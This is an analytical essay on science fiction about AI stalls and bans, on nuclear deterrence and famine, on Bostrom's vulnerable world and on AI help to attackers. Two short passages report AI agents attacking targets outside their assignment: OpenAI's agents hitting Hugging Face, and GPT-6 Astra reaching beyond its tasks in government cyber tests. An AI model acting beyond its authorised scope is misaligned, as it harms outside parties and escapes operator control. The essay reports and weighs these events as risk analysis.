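*A Deepness in the Sky* is set earlier, thousands of years after hardware and software stopped improving. Programmers work largely as archaeologists, searching layers of ancient code for something to reuse. One timekeeping program still counts seconds from the date an early computer operating system used as its zero point, though most people believe it counts from the first Moon landing.

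The characters regard AI as an old dream that failed. Readers of the other novel know that the characters live in the Slow Zone, where AI is impossible, but the characters themselves can't tell whether they have reached a physical limit or merely lack an idea. A society in a real stall couldn't tell either, so it could never be sure that the stall would last.

Civilisations in this novel rise and fall over centuries. Some collapse because planners have made their systems so efficient that nothing is left in reserve and a small failure spreads everywhere. The Qeng Ho, a culture of interstellar traders, broadcast technical knowledge so that fallen planets can recover sooner and become customers again. A civilisation confined to Earth could not recover this way, because it would have no traders outside the collapse to help it.

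The worst danger in Vinge's novel comes from the Emergents, a society that infects people with a modified virus to make them obsessed with one speciality, then uses them as components in computer systems. These slaves translate, write software and watch other people with an attention that no ordinary worker could sustain. They give the Emergents much of what AI would have. The captives eventually defeat the Emergents with the help of the alien species the Emergents had planned to conquer. A stall in AI progress would remove the risk of a machine takeover, but rulers would still want cheap, obedient intelligence.

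In Chiang's story, artificial minds take as long to develop as children do. A company sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from their owners. The company closes and most customers lose interest, but a small group keeps raising its digients for years. Then the virtual world becomes obsolete, and the owners can't afford to move the digients to a new one. One possible source of money is a firm that wants to turn copies of them into sexual partners. Humanity is never in danger, but the digients are, because they depend on people who can barely pay to keep them running.

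Chiang's premise is that nobody can compress twenty years of experience into a weekend. That would prevent an AI from designing and educating a better successor overnight. But digients could still multiply quickly, because people can copy one in moments once it has grown up, which is why the firm wants to buy. Language models have weakened the premise, since they learn within months from text that records people's experience. Chiang may still be right about judgement that people never write down, and METR's tests suggest that AI remains weak at tasks that need it.

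### Limits that people impose

More than ten thousand years before *Dune* begins, people rose up against computers and destroyed them. Religion now forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. In Herbert's account, people had let machines think for them in the hope of becoming free, but other people who owned machines, rather than the machines themselves, enslaved them.

Societies in *Dune* replace computers with specially trained people. Mentats calculate and analyse, and the navigators of a shipping guild find safe routes between the stars using a drug that gives them glimpses of the future. The drug comes from a single desert planet, so the ban on thinking machines has made the empire dependent on one product. Noble families hold power, and they own nuclear weapons that deter one another from using them on people. The hero, Paul Atreides, wins the throne by threatening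 to destroy the drug, but he can't prevent a holy war in his name. In the sequel, *Dune Messiah* (1969), Herbert puts the death toll at 61 billion.

Herbert has an answer to Vinge's objection that a ban only lets someone else get there first. Nearly everybody in *Dune* finds thinking machines abhorrent, so a rival who built one would have few allies and no respectable customers. Plan S, the proposed worldwide halt, relies on a milder form of the same disapproval. But Herbert's people came to feel this way only after a terrible war, and in his later novels the planet Ix profits by selling machines that nearly break the ban. His future also shows that a successful ban on AI isn't enough to make a civilisation safe or free.

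In *The Diamond Age*, the dangerous technology is nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Households and public buildings have matter compilers that can produce food, mattresses or almost anything else. The compilers need purified atoms and molecules, which arrive through a network of pipes called the Feed. Whoever controls the Feed's source can decide what people may make. The poor get basic goods free, and a wealthy society modelled on Victorian England runs much of the system and keeps its power.

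In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, the Feed pipes in the raw materials from which machines assemble goods. Some engineers and Chinese leaders want to replace it with the Seed, which would let anyone grow complex products without the pipes. China would no longer depend on foreigners, but any angry person could also grow weapons. Tiny defensive machines already patrol the air of the cities and fight tiny attackers, and people breathe in the dust from these battles. AI is useful but limited, and the extraordinary interactive book that educates Nell, a poor girl, still needs a human actress to voice it.

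In Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, control of the Feed gives those who depend on it a reason to develop a substitute, the Seed. It also gives rebels an obvious target, which they attack during the uprising. Nell interrupts the work on the Seed at the end, but she can't make anyone forget the idea. Plan A's control of chips has a similar weakness, since an algorithm that needed very few chips would let people do without the controlled supply, as the Seed would.

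Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* is set in San Diego in 2025. People wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses, which lay virtual scenery over the streets. Small groups can almost build weapons of mass destruction, so governments insist on hardware they can control, and their security services watch nearly everything. Vinge said while finishing the book that he used ubiquitous law enforcement to explain how the secret police could succeed against the hackers.

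European, Japanese and Indian intelligence officers discover that someone has tested a method of mind control that spreads through an infection. The culprit is Alfred Vaz, the senior Indian officer helping to lead the investigation. He believes that only mind control can permanently keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of madmen. Surveillance in this world works quite well against amateurs but offers little protection against someone at the top of the system. A retired poet, his granddaughter, some soldiers and a mysterious hacker called Rabbit spoil the plan. Vinge hints that Rabbit may be an AI, so a singularity may still be coming despite the surveillance.

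### Change at a person's own pace

Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" appeared in *Analog* in April 1989, according to Author Wars. It follows a woman who loves the mountains and does not want to become more than human. When she is young, a friend called Jack describes the coming singularity to her, and she finds it repellent. Decades later, when her body is failing, she swallows a capsule of microscopic machines that repair it. She then tries a device that connects her thoughts to a computer, and later accepts closer connections. Each step seems reasonable when she takes it, and by the end she has become a being her younger self could not have imagined.

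"The Gentle Seduction" is a borderline case. Superhuman minds arrive, so there is a singularity in Vinge's sense, but the heroine can follow the change because she decides when to take the next step. Some who rush ahead destroy themselves, but fear is dangerous too, and the people who survive are cautious without being afraid. In its description of the collection named after the story (Stiegler, 1990), the publisher calls technology the "gentle seducer" and emphasises hope.

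The title also has a less hopeful reading. Kulveit and colleagues fear a gradual loss of influence in which every step is voluntary and sensible, and a person in the middle of it might feel much as Stiegler's heroine does. Stiegler's most generous assumption is that she can take all the time she needs. Her freedom to do so depends on those who enhance themselves early leaving the others alone. If they competed with her for income or land, she would have to keep up with them whether she felt ready or not.

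### The case against singularity stories

In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at the Clarion West writing workshop issued a manifesto for what they called Mundane science fiction. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Geoff Ryman*, they promised a collection of stories without interstellar travel, aliens or alternative universes, but allowed robotics, virtual reality, enhanced genomes and nanotechnology. They argued that dreams of plentiful new worlds encourage people to waste this one. The same objection applies to a singularity that solves every problem or makes every problem irrelevant.

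In *Geoff Ryman* (2011), an interview with the science-fiction magazine Locus, Ryman said that Mundane fiction is about "total social change". He said that television writers who took their scientific advisers seriously would have to reimagine the whole society around the technology. By that standard, a story fails if it has godlike computers but families and jobs are the same as when the author wrote it.

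In *On Mundane SF*, the novelist and mathematician Rudy Rucker (2007) mocked the movement by imagining a student who would rather write like Jane Austen but has settled for science fiction because mainstream publishing is hard to enter. The joke is a little unfair, since the movement welcomes nanotechnology and altered genomes. A better objection is that writers can only judge plausibility by what they know. Few people in 2004 would have considered a program that writes most of its makers' code a modest extension of existing technology, but such a program existed 22 years later.

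Stross made a more direct case in his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*. He was tired of readers who concluded from *Accelerando* that he expected a singularity. He discusses superhuman AI, uploading minds into computers, and the idea that we already live in a simulation, and admits that he can't prove any of them impossible.

Stross argues that human intelligence developed in human bodies because it helped them survive, and that much of what came with it would be useless in a machine. Customers want a computer that understands a hint, but not one that gets bored or has plans of its own. Stross, for example, doesn't want a car that argues with him about where to go. Switching off a conscious machine might also count as murder, so governments might restrict such research as they restrict destructive research on embryos. Borrowing an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder,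 he suggests that designers could build AI whose sense of self is centred on the person it serves. Such a machine would have no more reason to turn on its owner than people have to attack themselves. Stross therefore expects "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

He thinks the mind may be easier to copy than the body's relationship with its surroundings, and he predicts a religious war before uploading becomes common. He considers the simulation argument impossible to test from inside. He concludes that it would be unwise to live as though any of this were going to happen in his lifetime.

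Readers quickly found the weak points in Stross's essay. One replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-interested AI tomorrow if they could. Another noticed that Stross had argued only against AI modelled on human beings, which leaves open whether some other kind could improve itself. That objection is stronger now that AI helps to write its successors, which doesn't require boredom or consciousness, and companies compete to sell agents that pursue a goal for hours. Stross also thought people would be at risk only if they had self-destructive impulses, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI wasn't trying to destroy anything.

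The same discussion includes a defence of slow development similar to Chiang's. A commenter predicts that a newly built AI equal to a human being would probably begin by "trying to eat its left foot", like any baby. The economist Robin Hanson made a different argument in "The Betterness Explosion", published the same day as Stross's essay. He suggested that "intelligence" is a summary word for many separate abilities, so there may be no single discovery that would improve them all. Hanson's argument is stronger than Stross's argument about what customers want, because it doesn't depend on AI resembling people or on anyone's restraint.

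### A happy future written to specification

Most novelists choose their own premises. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, gave writers a future and asked them to explain how the world had got there. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes because it thought that media depictions of the future were overwhelmingly dystopian. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists the conditions for 2045:

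- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- The world still has its problems, but it has avoided large wars and disasters on a global scale.
- Life is not dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

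Each team had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure for every year. Teams also had to write two day-in-the-life accounts, answer a set of questions and make a piece of art, music or video. According to The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research organisation whose entry shared fourth place, about 500 groups or individuals registered and 144 groups finished.

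The specification makes an intelligence explosion very hard to include. If AGI had improved itself without limit for five years, the old balance of power between America, Europe and China would almost certainly not have survived. Entrants had to find a gentle way to limit AGI's self-improvement, because they couldn't use a war or a collapse.

"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, imagines one of the strangest futures. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about the contest, describes its 2045, in which limited AI has remade daily life but the only AGI, DeepMind's Siren, is kept away from it. Siren has composed music and written a few books on approved subjects, and the company screens and monitors even the people who listen to the music. High computing costs slowed AI down, and political quarrels made it hard to fund. Nearly everyone thinks the ordinary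 systems are already intelligent, so hardly anybody else is trying to build AGI.

The ordinary AI systems could replace every office worker, but political and personal reasons prevent this. Most office work is office politics and sessions with an AI therapist to recover from it. Travel is cheap and energy is almost free. People live in separate media worlds and can't agree on what is real. The team's leader, Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, told the Future of Life Institute that the largest of these worlds would be Chinese, with machines helping people express gratitude to their parents correctly. He said hundreds of millions of other people would be trapped in pornographic worlds, "effectively mind-controlled by AI".

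For this to end well, or at least to be going well in 2045, Siren's quarantine must never fail. Other companies and countries must not build a second AGI, though DeepMind has shown that it can be done. The great powers must stay at peace while their governments lose much of their authority. Vassar himself said that even one AGI made the world unstable, and that the world would eventually need a more permanent solution. He found it "extremely contrived" that people would handle AGI carefully enough to survive, even if it developed this slowly. He expected real progress to be even slower, and thought that this would save us.

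Mako Yass, who won first prize with "To Light", told the Future of Life Institute that he entered partly because others said nobody could meet the specification. He assumed that researchers would develop tests that reveal what an AI intends and expects. In his example, a team reports that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads to a global alliance, which builds safe AI behind tight security. His 2045 is much happier than Vassar's, with drugs against ageing, uploaded minds and wealth distributed almost equally. No such test exists yet, and the scenario also depends on governments believing its result.

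### What a novel can be evidence of

Readers can't infer from a novel's plot what its author expects, let alone what will happen in the world. Vinge expected a singularity but wrote novels that kept it away from his characters, while Stross thought it unlikely and wrote one of the best-known novels about it. The ban on thinking machines in *Dune* lasts for ten thousand years because Herbert wanted a universe of human schemers, so it isn't evidence of how long a real treaty would last.

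Plots also distort how disasters are averted. A girl, a poet or a starship captain steps in when almost everything is lost, because a competent inspector who finds the problem three years earlier would make a dull story. Most of the works in the table present other people with powerful tools as the main danger. Their agreement is weak evidence that this is true, because novelists need antagonists whom readers can understand, which is also why superhuman minds are so hard to write.

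Fiction is much better than policy papers at exposing the steps a plan has left out. A policy paper can propose that governments control nanotechnology without explaining how. Stephenson had to decide where the atoms come from, who owns the pipes, what the poor receive and what happens when somebody cuts the supply. Chiang had to consider what becomes of a digital companion when its maker goes out of business. That looked like a minor question in 2010, but in August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and had to restore it for paying customers within days, after users protested that they had lost a friend.

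Schroeder (2011), in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, argues that foresight is less about prediction than about guarding against surprise. Planners therefore usually write several scenarios, often four, to get away from the "default future" that everybody assumes. A single novel can't do this, but a reader can compare several novels by asking who maintains each brake on technology and who would gain by breaking it. The owners of the Feed maintain it, and everybody who depends on them would gain from a substitute. This question is more useful than the story's ending because historians and economists can check whether real controls on supply have encouraged substitutes.

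*Rainbows End* is set in 2025, so we can now check its predictions. Vinge was wrong about the gadgets. Hardly anyone wore computing contact lenses in 2025, and hundreds of millions of people used chatbots unlike anything he had given his characters. Reaching 2025 doesn't settle whether he was right to fear that small groups would acquire weapons of mass destruction, because that danger can grow for years before anyone uses the weapons.

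## War, engineered pandemics and widely available weapons

Nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to make viruses would still exist if some obstacle kept AI from improving itself. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion hope that a friendly superintelligence would end such dangers by inventing defences or keeping the peace. Without one, humanity would have to live with them until people found another solution. If the danger is the same every year, a catastrophe is more likely over fifty years than over ten, so slower progress may increase the total risk by prolonging exposure.

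Fast progress has its own dangers, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, there would have been more than one nuclear close call a year on average. It also quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks". Slower progress gives people longer to think and delays new weapons. Whether it increases the total danger depends on whether people use the extra years to make each year safer.

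### How deterrence works and fails

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. As Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), this depends on weapons that can survive the first strike. Both superpowers had them by the mid-1960s, most importantly missiles on submarines that an attacker couldn't find. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock also protected the ability to retaliate, but it made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos protected it too, but a large force of them could threaten the other side's weapons.

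Deterrence can fail even if neither government wants a war. In 1962 a Soviet naval captain wrongly believed that war had broken out, and his fellow officer Vasili Arkhipov had to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear strike.

Technology can also weaken a country's ability to retaliate, and a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them early. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for part of the Cold War, American surveillance could locate Soviet missile submarines well enough to attack them at very short notice. Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones now threaten deterrence again, especially for countries with small arsenals. These technologies could improve a great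 deal without superintelligence.

Experts disagree about how much luck it took to get through the Cold War. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war between one in three and one in two. One estimate, based on recorded near misses, puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war over the whole period at less than even. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of war was always very low. The peace between the superpowers doesn't settle the matter, because it would be unsurprising on either view. Vinge, whose Return to MADness scenario ends in such a war, wrote that mutual assured destruction "got us through the 20th century alive", but he listed its true danger among the things nobody knows.

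### Famine after a nuclear war

Most victims of a nuclear war might die far from any explosion. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests, according to research led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and described in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. Xia's team started from six possible amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere and used a climate model to calculate how much light, warmth and rain would still reach farmland and the oceans. They then used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have.

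| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the temperature over farmland falls by up to 15°C, and three to four years later the world's crops provide about 90 percent fewer calories. Even the smallest war cuts crop calories by 7 percent, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most countries, although hungry refugees would probably try to reach them.

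The famine figures depend as much on politics as on the weather. They come from a scenario in which countries stop trading food and switch half of their animal feed to human use, and each government feeds as many citizens as it can while the rest get nothing. If people shared food equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the crops they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The models also leave out hardier crops and emergency foods such as seaweed, which would save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths. Even the worst case leaves food for more than a billion people, so humanity could survive the war if those people could rebuild.

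The dispute over nuclear winter is mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where it stays for years. Rain washes out lower-lying smoke within weeks. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot would not rise high enough to change the climate much. Scientists who had predicted severe cooling, including members of Xia's team, replied that the simulated district contained too little flammable material.

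Xia's team points to the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020. Sunlight heated the smoke, which rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. This is good evidence that soot can rise, but those fires released at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table. They also don't show how much of a bombed city would burn. The famine estimates for small wars are therefore the most doubtful. A war with thousands of warheads would be a catastrophe even without cooling.

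### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), this left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China.

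China refuses to join a new nuclear arms treaty, and Russia wants it to cover Britain and France. China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives a projection of about 1,000 by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for America and Russia. Deterrence is also harder to balance among three large powers. If each wanted as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of numbers could satisfy all three.

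On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

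Such pledges have occasionally led to arms reductions. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recalls that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same pledge in 1985, and that their countries agreed in 1987 to eliminate a category of missiles and in 1991 to cut their strategic arsenals. But those two countries had arsenals of similar size, whereas China's is smaller, which gives it a reason to wait until it has caught up. The lapse of nuclear inspections is also a poor sign for Plan A, which would require America and China to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres.

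### The urn of inventions

Only states have nuclear weapons, and states have something to lose. Vinge also asked how close technology is to giving "irritable individuals the power to kill us all". Bostrom's paper takes up this question by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

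Nuclear weapons have done harm but have not destroyed civilization, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have learned it from his warnings or discovered it themselves. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes, and many cities would still have been destroyed.

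Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

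He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different responses:

| Type | His example | What causes the devastation | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | very effective policing |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | powerful states gain by attacking first | global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | many people each profit from an act that does a little harm | global governance |
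| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | a technology has a hidden danger that responsible people miss | more caution before its use |

Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the whole planet into more strangelets if a physics experiment produced them. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but their calculations can be wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

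A weapon that anyone could make would be a Type 1 vulnerability even if each use destroyed only one city, since hundreds of people might use it. A disease that could kill billions after a single release would also be a Type 1 vulnerability, even if five moderately skilled people needed a year to make it. Bostrom's hypothesis is therefore most worrying in biology, where a pathogen can multiply by itself.

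### The arithmetic of many attackers

Suppose each person able to carry out a devastating attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, independently of everyone else. If there are N such people, the chance that none of them attacks in a given year is 0.999999^N, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999999^N.

| People able to attack | Chance of an attack in a year | Average time between attacks |
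|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 year |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | about 5 weeks |

The danger in this calculation grows because more people have the means, not because anyone becomes more malicious. One in a million is only an illustration, although Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, most of whom will never have the necessary skills. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because one successful attack would show others what they could do.

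Stopping a given share of attacks lowers the risk as much as reducing the number of people capable of them by the same share. If a million people were capable and the authorities stopped nine attacks in ten, the chance of a successful attack in a year would fall from 63 to 9.5 percent. If they stopped 99 in 100, it would fall to 1 percent. But a tool that gave the same ability to ten times as many people would cancel a tenfold improvement in defence.

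Reducing the number of people who want to attack helps much more when few people are able to. If 1,000 people were capable, halving the share who are willing would halve the risk, but if ten million were capable, an attack would remain almost certain. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the overall risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. His estimate is low because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a future technology would require to devastate civilisation, so halving the number of willing attackers would prevent disaster only in a narrow range of cases.

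### A remedy that could become permanent

Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world output.

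Policing at home doesn't prevent states from attacking each other, and one state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone. A global authority would therefore have to enforce the rules on governments too. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could, in principle, serve as that authority.

He also thinks it may be too late to start building such a system once the threat is visible. If a laboratory published a result that anyone could turn into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond. They could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", in which whoever takes power has the means of oppression ready to use.

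That is the strongest reason to reject his remedy. Dictatorships have ended because their subjects organised in secret, because soldiers changed sides, or because other countries defeated them. A world government that watched everyone might prevent all three, and Bostrom concedes that a pernicious ideology could capture it and end political progress. A civilisation can recover from losing 15 percent of its people but not, by definition, from permanent tyranny. Accepting a serious risk of such a tyranny to avoid regional disasters would be a mistake. The choice is harder only if the weapon could kill everybody.

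*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes for the sake of argument that black balls exist and still rejects worldwide surveillance by states as the answer. Constant surveillance might also radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop. Bostrom doesn't claim that his remedies would be desirable overall. He suggests that several independent bodies might have to approve any use of the system, and that each official might see only the information needed for a decision. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might forestall a much worse one after an attack. Both points are reasonable, but the safeguards would have to hold under every future government, including one facing an emergency.

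### How much AI helps attackers today

The best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them access to either only the internet or the internet plus leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

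In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. At growing cells, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

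The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners found it hard to get accurate answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. By the end, the AI users found AI less helpful than they had in the second week, while the people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary student into a virologist within two months. But only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help at all. Even if the AI group had produced ten successes instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, organised groups or newer models. And we can learn little from an average about the rare, talented people who matter most when there are many potential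 attackers.

Developers have since become more worried about skilled attackers. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although the company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a team with laboratory skills can use advice that a beginner can't, and can recognise some of the mistakes in it. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it was judging what the model could do rather than measuring what people did with it.

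The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because testers can let AI attack a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found in 2026 that AI was improving at the institute's cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September it reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI's agents had already shown such behaviour outside simulations in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. But people can repair the damage from most cyberattacks, so this evidence suggests frequent and expensive disruption more than the end of civilisation.

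### Whether defence can keep pace

Defenders don't need to stop all dangerous research if they can get protective technology into use first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, and d/acc is based on the same idea. It can work only where protection is possible. Nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so surviving that threat depends on deterrence, restraint and smaller arsenals.

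Software is the most favourable case for defenders. A company can use AI to search its own code for flaws before an attacker sees it, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. But many organisations install patches late, and some old machines can't run them. In the Open Frontier scenario, attackers outpace defenders even though AI progress has slowed.

Disease is harder to stop because people can't install a repair overnight. Early detection matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak fifteen days sooner means one eighth as many cases when the response begins. Monitoring for unfamiliar diseases, cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective equipment would work against many pathogens, including natural ones. Vaccines come later because they have to fit the disease, and officials can delay them further even when the science is fast.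 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

Screening acts earlier, by keeping the necessary materials away from attackers. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request and who they are. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA for customers, so that nobody else needs a machine for making it. He also recommends background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. These measures intrude on far fewer people than universal surveillance, but one careless supplier could undo much of the benefit.

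Gradual progress gives defenders time to find weaknesses and learn from small attacks, but it also gives potential attackers time to obtain cheaper tools. In a stall, the best AI stops improving but copies of it keep spreading, so the number of people able to carry out an attack could keep rising for years. When AI spreads slowly through the economy, the delay may hurt defenders more, because a criminal needs only a computer to use new AI, while a hospital needs a budget, a contract and staff training before it can use a new security system.

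Governments can shorten this delay by paying for defences where the owners can't or won't. They can replace the oldest systems in hospitals and water companies, require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and give defenders access to new models before the public gets them. Early access helps most when the model's developer is far ahead. If open models follow within three months, as they did in the British government's evidence, a hospital has three months to repair its systems.

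## Collapse, recovery and settlement beyond Earth

Even if defences fail and a war or an epidemic destroys most of industrial civilisation, the future counts as survivable if people can rebuild. In his Wheel of Time scenario, Vinge assumed that they would have to rebuild repeatedly. He asked how many people and how much technology humanity would lose in each collapse, how long the cycles would last, and whether full recovery is possible. He also wished for better references on the subject, and a few have appeared since.

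### What the Black Death shows

The Black Death of 1347 to 1351 is the best-documented case of a large society losing much of its population within a few years. It killed between 23 and 60 percent of Europeans, according to estimates in a 2019–2020 draft on recovery by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. Europe took up to two centuries to regain its earlier population, and England took longer. Technology kept improving in the meantime, including ships and guns. Gutenberg began printing with movable type around 1450, when Europe still had far fewer people than before the plague.

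Each survivor also had up to twice as much land and equipment. Some historians think the resulting high wages encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines and so helped cause the industrial revolution. Rodriguez notes that this is disputed, and the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains disappeared within a century.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilisation is resilient and would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died. The Black Death only partly supports his argument, because it left fields, buildings and books intact, and most survivors already knew how to grow food. A modern city depends on electricity, fuel and food from far away, and few of its inhabitants could replace any of them.

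### How deep a collapse could go

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Robin Hanson, 2007) explains why a disaster might do far more harm than it causes directly. A productive society relies on many specialised systems, and if one fails for long, the rest can stop too. People also cooperate partly because they expect to need a good reputation later, so a judge who fears for his life may take a bribe he would normally refuse. Others then expect theft to go unpunished and stop investing in anything a thief could take.

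Hanson uses a power law to estimate how large disasters can get. The chance of an event with severity above s is P = ks^−α, where k is a constant and the exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is below 1, an event ten times as deadly is more than a tenth as likely, so the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. He collected the exponents below from published studies, and the other columns follow from them.

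| Type of disaster | Exponent for deaths | Relative chance of an event ten times as deadly | Expected deaths at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 4% | 0.4 times as many |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 26% | 2.6 times as many |
| Wars | 0.41 | 39% | 3.9 times as many |
| Measles and whooping cough | 0.26 | 55% | 5.5 times as many |

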